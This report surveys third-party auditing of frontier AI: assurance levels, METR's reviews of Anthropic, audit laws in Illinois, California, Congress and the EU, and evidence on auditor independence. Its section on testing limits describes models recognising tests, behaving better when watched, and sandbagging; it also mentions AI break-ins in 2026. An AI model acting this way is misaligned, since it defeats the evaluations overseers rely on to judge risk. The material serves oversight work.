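An audit report should set out the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, and the conclusions and the reasons for them. It should also recommend how to fix any problems. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

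The follow-up establishes whether the company acted on the findings. METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and in October 2025 it published its recommendations along with what OpenAI had done about them. Without such an account, readers can't tell whether a company fixed the problems an audit found.

Financial auditors return once a year, which is too slow for much of what an AI company does. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. Software would continuously check for changes in the product's settings, and a new model or a serious accident would trigger an extra review. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to a review of this kind. Two outside firms published their findings on the same day that OpenAI published its own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI,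 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work in which the auditor verifies a company's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish.

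Since audits differ so much in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
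| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, training and test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results; broken procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full model internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
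| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers are using, but still assumes that nobody is lying. At AAL-3 the auditor mostly stops assuming this. An AAL-4 audit should convince even a hostile outsider, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might need audits at this level to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

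Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and because even a brief outside check is better evidence than a company's own word. They admit that some other professions would not call it an audit. An AAL-1 auditor learns a fair amount about one system but little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon because the newest models carry the largest and least understood risks.

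In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were much less certain of those dates. The hardest problem at the upper levels is showing that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

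$1 million is a tiny share of the leading companies' revenue, so their executives are likely to worry less about the cost than about engineers' time and the risk of leaks.

### When the industry thinks outside assessment helps

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, takes a more cautious view. It says outside assessors can confirm a company's work, test its claims by different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. It considers them most valuable when a model is near or past a danger threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far below any threshold, it says a limited check of the company's own work may be enough.

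The Forum also thinks assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, and that their work cannot replace a company's internal safety processes. Its members are the companies that auditors would examine, so they have an interest in keeping control over the timing and extent of audits. Still, experts are scarce, and having them spend months on a model that can do little harm would be wasteful.

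The weakness in the Forum's approach is that the company usually decides whether a model is near a threshold. If it misjudges this, it may not call in the outsiders who could have corrected it. A minimum level of audit for every frontier company, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would reduce that problem, though some of the audits would be unnecessary.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR to review several of them. In the first review, from October 2025, METR (2025) compared drafts with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. Two reviews from 2026 show more fully what such reviews can achieve.

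#### The staff survey

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the evidence. METR started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May, nine weeks after it started.

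For this review, METR received an internal document with details of the evidence and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, but it did not receive special access to the model. It also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk.

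Anthropic contacted five employees who had at first answered differently, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it and wrote a second version of its review on that basis.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of the model without any credible report of such automation. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

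METR found the faults in the survey because it could read the questions and ask what had happened to the five answers. Testing the model would not have exposed these faults. METR's access was still limited, since it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with those employees.

#### The redacted evidence

METR had much more access in autumn 2026, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

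*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic described a significant speedup in its research from AI, but one that had not reached a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it omitted how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup might be.

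Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

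Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence about how a company speeds up its research would interest its competitors. But a company could use the same right to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell the difference without trusting METR.

A smaller review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was by contrast based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Of the three reviews, the one with the deepest access contained the least evidence that the public could read. This trade-off may become common, though three reviews of one company are too few to be sure.

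The November assessment also fits awkwardly into the four levels. METR saw more than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but it examined one risk and not the whole company.

### What testing cannot settle

#### Models and their software change

Auditors test a model for a limited time; METR, for example, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. Once a model is on sale, its provider can change its standing instructions, filters or tools, sometimes without announcing the change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A report should therefore name the exact version and settings the auditor examined and state which changes would invalidate its conclusions.

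The software around a model affects how risky it is, even if the model stays the same. A model that can only chat may be fairly harmless, but it is much less so when another company connects it to email, a payment system and a long-term memory. Conversely, strict controls can make a risky model safe enough to use. In the Chicago example, an audit of the frontier provider could have found the model sound, but it would not have revealed that the software company let its repair agent close a carbon monoxide complaint without asking a person. That would have required an audit of the agent as well.

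#### Strong models outgrow the tests

To show that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of additional evidence that Anthropic had shared.

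To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests as supporting evidence. As models get harder to test, evaluators may have to depend more on what the company tells them, which makes it more important that someone can verify it.

#### Models can recognise a test

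A model may behave better when it seems to be in a test. It may also deliberately do badly so that its abilities seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said one limit of its analysis was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary work, or study records of how the model behaved with real users. Auditors with white-box access can also examine and change the model's internal activity, which auditors who can only send queries cannot do. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers identified internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed it, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

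Models can also mistake real systems for a simulation, as happened in some of the break-ins of 2026, so bad behaviour in an obvious simulation may still point to a real risk. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises gives an auditor only weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

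## Laws that require, license or register AI auditors

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR wrote. A law can take some of these choices away from the company. Interest in such laws is growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

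Existing laws may require AI companies to hire an auditor, license or officially designate auditors, or register them. Licensing or designation means that a government judges whether an auditor is competent and independent. To register, an auditor gives its details, pays a fee and accepts rules of conduct, but nobody necessarily tests its skill. Illinois requires an audit but does not license auditors. California will designate and register auditors, but no AI company has to use them.

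### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois SB 315 requires every large frontier provider to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. The enrolled text sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal models and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly.

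This is a compliance audit, so it can only be as strict as the company's own promises. A company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could pass with a weak filter. The auditor may recommend better procedures, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

#### Who may do the audit

The company chooses its own auditor, without advance approval from the state. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. In financial auditing, those standards are a detailed rulebook. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

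Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The long record of financial auditing bears on whether such rules are enough to keep an auditor independent.

#### What the auditor sees and reports

The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on its premises, or by restricting copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews or access to computer systems. An auditor could argue that it needs both, since it must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but the company would have some grounds to refuse.

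The auditor's report must:

- describe any material departures from the requirements, the reasons for them, and possible improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- explain the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company redacts the report itself, under the same rules as for its transparency reports.

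The text is unclear on whether officials can see the full report. One clause gives them access on request, but only "with redactions". Another exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records law, which suggests the drafters expected officials to have some. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so an attorney general who sued could probably obtain it through the court.

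A company that fails to have the audit done faces the same penalties as for other breaches of the Act. Criticism from the auditor does not by itself lead to a penalty, though the attorney general could use the report to pursue any breach it describes. The Act does not penalise auditors for careless work.

### California's designated auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and its companion, AB 1405, became law the same day. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the pair as a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry for AI auditors. Some earlier commentary, now out of date, describes SB 813 as dead.

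SB 813 gives the job of designating IVOs to California's Government Operations Agency, which must write the application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028. According to the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the measurements behind its assessment;
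- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages conflicts of interest, and accepts only fees at reasonable market rates that do not depend on its findings;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or managerial ties.

The agency must also decide how it will suspend or remove an IVO. Possible grounds include misleading statements in an audit report, poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The working groups that help develop the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but their employers may later hire the auditors whose qualifications the engineers are helping to define.

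The 2028 deadline is for the rules, not the first designation, so California may not have designated anyone when the first Illinois audits begin.

SB 813 does not require anyone to be audited, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The statute expressly leaves companies free to develop, sell and use AI without hiring an IVO. Designating an IVO also does not mean that the state endorses any model the IVO assesses.

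A company might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or an insurer, to obtain an audit that a court can treat as relevant evidence, or to carry out its Illinois audit. The agency is supposed to reduce duplicate work where practicable, for example by accepting reports companies commissioned to meet similar requirements. Otherwise, demand for California's IVOs will depend largely on other governments and private customers.

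Under SB 813, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, but it does not have to publish what it found at any company. The public may therefore not learn more about particular AI companies.

### California's auditor registry

AB 1405 goes further in one respect by restricting who may do certain audits. The agency must open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have started in 2027.

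SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the registry uses this definition, an auditor who checks whether a provider follows its SB 53 safety framework would probably have to register. An evaluator who only measures whether a model can find security holes probably would not, unless state law required the company to run that test.

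Registered auditors must give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not look for a job at the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the law would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job there, but legislators replaced that requirement with this weaker rule.

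Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. A removed auditor could no longer sell covered audits in California, which is a serious sanction for a firm that depends on this work.

AB 1405 exempts registered auditors who are licensed accountants from some of its rules on disclosure and independence if they meet certain conditions. These accountants already answer to the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate if the agency finds that one of them has broken AB 1405. The exemption avoids overlapping rules and should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. But accountancy rules were written for financial statements, and the board will need technical help to judge whether an accountant tested a model's safeguards properly.

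Two other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut can approve up to five IVOs under a pilot programme. The cap lets officials watch each one closely, but it also limits companies' choice and makes it harder to compare different approaches. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Less than three weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill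 introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. It would combine a compulsory audit with licensed auditors, which no state has done for frontier AI.

#### A compliance audit for large companies

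The bill sorts companies by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI. This would cover a company that spends heavily but sells little, which the state laws miss because they count only revenue.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each large company to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Much of its wording matches Illinois's law, including the ban on financial interests and the 30 days for publication. But it would also give the auditor a right to timely access to staff and computer systems. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, so a company that ignored the audit for a month could owe about $30 million.

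#### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over the three years. As well as the yearly audit, it would need a federally licensed IVO to assess it continuously. The Under Secretary for AI Security, an official in the Commerce Department, would issue a licence only after finding that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its assessment plan was adequate.

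The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and precautions are good enough, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. A weak filter that passed an Illinois audit could therefore fail the IVO's assessment. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

Each assessment would follow a fixed timetable:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
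2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report directly to the government would make it harder for a company to delay bad news. Officials could also see the full report and challenge redactions they considered too broad. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report that. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend the model.

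The standard the IVO applies is less satisfactory. The IVO accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model could speed up drug research but adds a small chance of a deadly engineered pandemic. Experts may disagree enormously about the size of both the benefit and the risk, and even if they agreed, they would have to decide how many cures justify the added danger. The bill leaves much of that decision to a private organisation, though the Under Secretary could limit its discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

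#### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. It might also lead them to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations that distract from the important ones.

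The main sanction for poor work is losing the licence, because the bill would shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The bill's daily penalties for breaking the assessment rules apply to AI companies, not IVOs.

#### The effect on state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It would probably override Illinois's compulsory audit. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are more likely to survive, since they mostly regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire them. The Great American AI Act would go further, blocking for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, but it was still a discussion draft in December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

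### The Assure Act's state-assigned evaluators

California may soon go beyond designating auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the Assure Act, on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Both houses would have to pass the bill before it went to the governor who succeeds Newsom in January 2027.

AB 1 would amend SB 53. According to the summary in the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers, meaning those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the break-ins of summer 2026.

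If evaluators were assigned, a company could no longer choose an auditor likely to go easy on it. An evaluator who works inside the company could also notice changes that a yearly audit would miss. American bank regulators already keep examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. However, more people would have access to the company's secrets, and an evaluator who spends years with the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them.

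The state could act on the evaluators' findings. Newsweek reports that the bill would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, a power the office lacks under SB 53.

Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB* and expects something similar to pass, though he thinks legislators need to fix its technical problems. He notes that it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is among the bill's sponsors, which improves its prospects. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act could override much of the bill.

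A second bill from the same day, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would create a narrower audit. AI developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between risk reduction, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. That could make it harder for a company to promise more safety research than it does.

### Notified bodies in the EU

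The EU's AI Act requires outside checks for only some high-risk systems. Who does the checking depends on the type of system.

For hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses, the provider does its own assessment. A company that sells CV-ranking software to a supermarket chain, for example, does not need an outside auditor.

**Permitted biometric systems** include those that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, or infer their emotions. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied official European standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. If none exist or the provider departs from them, a notified body must assess the system. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does this instead.

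When a product containing AI has its own EU safety rules, those rules determine who checks it. A notified body must already assess most medical software that guides diagnosis or treatment, and it will check for compliance with the AI Act in the same assessment.

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality controls and technical documents against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark, the label that allows a product to be sold across the EU. National authorities can investigate later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the system first. EU lawmakers chose this approach partly because certifiers had little experience with AI outside traditional products. They presented it as suitable for an initial phase, so the list of systems that need a notified body could grow.

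A notified body examines the provider's quality system and the technical documents for the particular AI system. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and examine the training data. It can inspect the trained model only if other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. In the terms of the previous section, it normally starts with outside-the-box access and gets white-box access as a last resort.

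If a notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market. The American auditors have no such power. A certificate lasts up to four years for biometric systems and other listed uses, or up to five for AI in regulated products, and the provider can apply to renew it. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned the change in advance and the notified body has already reviewed it. This exception allows for systems that continue to learn after sale.

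The provider chooses the notified body and pays it. The body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and cannot sell consultancy that would compromise that independence. A notified body that breaks its obligations can lose its designation and be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These checks will begin only when the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

### External evaluators for general-purpose models

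The EU's code of practice expects companies that signed it to bring in independent external evaluators when they assess a model with systemic risk. These evaluators test the model but do not audit the company's compliance with the law. Frontier models do not need a certificate from a notified body.

The code lets a company skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. In this second case, the company must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

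Both exceptions are reasonable, given how few experts there are. But the first has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's approach, because the company itself judges whether it needs outsiders.

Qualified evaluators must have relevant expertise, technical skill and adequate security, and must agree to protect the company's confidential information. The company sends any of their available reports to the EU AI Office, along with its own account of the model's risks. If it used no external evaluators, it must justify that. The public may get only a summary.

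The company's duty continues after release, when it must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception. It also promises not to retaliate against those who test the model and publish their findings responsibly. SB 53 gives outside researchers narrower protection.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, whether or not the company signed the code.

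### How the rules compare

Most of these rules let the company choose its own auditor. AB 1 would be a clear exception, but the table leaves it out because legislators may still change the details. The last column covers only penalties in the law or bill itself, though an auditor might also face a lawsuit under ordinary law.

| Law or proposal | Is an audit compulsory? | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Penalty for a bad audit |
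|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large providers | The provider | The provider | The provider in full; the state and the public with redactions | None |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an IVO | Normally the company, at market rates | No rule on publishing findings | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 | The company | Normally the company | The company | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general |
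| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer | The developer | The developer in full; the public with redactions; the Commerce Department apparently in full | None |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Normally the developer | The developer and the Commerce Department in full; the public with redactions | Loss of licence |
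| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Yes, for some biometric systems and regulated products | The provider, except for systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities | The provider | The provider; authorities on request | Loss of designation; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU code of practice, external evaluators | Signing is voluntary; signatories must use evaluators unless an exception applies | The provider | Normally the provider | The provider and the EU AI Office; sometimes the public in summary | None in the code |

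## Auditor independence and the record of paid audits

Nearly all the laws described so far let an AI company choose and pay its auditor. Their independence clauses ban shareholdings and fees that depend on the result, but they don't stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor next year. Other industries have used this arrangement for decades, and researchers have measured how well it works.

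### What a strict report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor discovers that an AI company released a model before finishing its safety tests. If the auditor reports this, the company will hire another auditor next year, and the first will lose $20 million in future fees. If the auditor writes a lenient report, it keeps the client but has a 5% chance of being exposed and paying a penalty.

The expected cost of the lenient report is 5% of the penalty. A strict report makes financial sense only if that cost is more than $20 million, so the penalty must exceed $20 million ÷ 0.05, or $400 million. In general, the penalty has to be larger than the lost fees divided by the chance of exposure.

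"Penalty" here means everything the auditor loses if somebody exposes it, including fines, damages and the loss of other clients. The example also assumes that a strict report always loses the client, that the $20 million is pure profit, and that the auditor cares only about its expected profit. The answer changes a lot if these assumptions are wrong.

| Change to the example | A strict report pays if the penalty exceeds |
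|---|---|
| None | $400 million |
| The auditor would give up $5 million to avoid signing a misleading report | $300 million |
| A strict report loses the client only half the time | $200 million |
| The auditor would have spent $12 million doing the lost work | $160 million |
| The chance of exposure is 20% | $100 million |

Damage to an auditor's reputation can make up much of the penalty. If exposure would drive away other clients worth $250 million, fines and damages only need to exceed $150 million. A reputation for strictness can also attract work, because a company's customers may trust it more if its auditor is hard to please.

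Small auditors are harder to deter. An auditor that earns $20 million from each of three clients would lose $60 million if the government revoked its licence, far less than $400 million. Professional pride may still keep such an auditor honest, but the threat of losing its licence would not be enough by itself.

An unpaid auditor can face similar pressure. If the company decides whom to invite, a non-profit that publishes a harsh review may lose access to the next model.

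### The case for competing private regulators

Some scholars think competition between private auditors would make AI safer, despite this conflict of interest. Weil (2026) summarises and criticises their proposals in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, favours a version called "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned Ball's idea into a model law.

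Suppose a legislature decided that no AI model may give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Under these proposals, private regulators would choose the tests and safeguards. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could switch to another that offered to achieve the same result more cheaply or quickly. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that was too lenient.

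The main attraction of private regulators is that they could change their tests as soon as a new model made them obsolete, while a legislature may need years to change a rule. Competition would also reward regulators that found better tests. But the government would struggle to judge the results, because years without an attack could mean either that the safeguards worked or that nobody had tried.

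Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, which republished his essay. He agrees that governments are poorly placed to certify AI models, but he expects companies to shop for the most lenient regulator, leading regulators to compete on leniency. He compares these regulators to the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued those investments chose and paid the agencies.

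Research on rating agencies supports the comparison. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two teams inside one agency, in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt investments more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. According to Raji and colleagues, car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed their car.

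Supporters of private regulators often mention Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust its mark. Weil replies that UL built its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He adds that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might injure, so they want an honest test. An AI model that breaks into another company's computers harms somebody who never bought it, so customers have less reason to demand strict testing.

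Weil also doubts that licensing would solve the problem, because a government that could tell which regulators were too lenient would already have much of the expertise it was trying to hire. He would make insurers do the checking instead, since they have to pay if they misjudge the risk.

His point about expertise is only partly right, because checking a sample of an auditor's work takes far fewer specialists than auditing every company. A trial in India that used this kind of checking is probably the best available evidence on how to make paid auditors more honest.

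### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of many polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

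But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories in the state's two largest cities and randomly chose about half to follow new rules:

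- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

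The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also visited a sample of these factories to see how accurate the ordinary audits were.

#### False reports

In the ordinary audits, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, but still high enough to be believable. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

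The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Max Bazerman and colleagues have drawn on psychology to argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they want to. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives made auditors much more honest, although they still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

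#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

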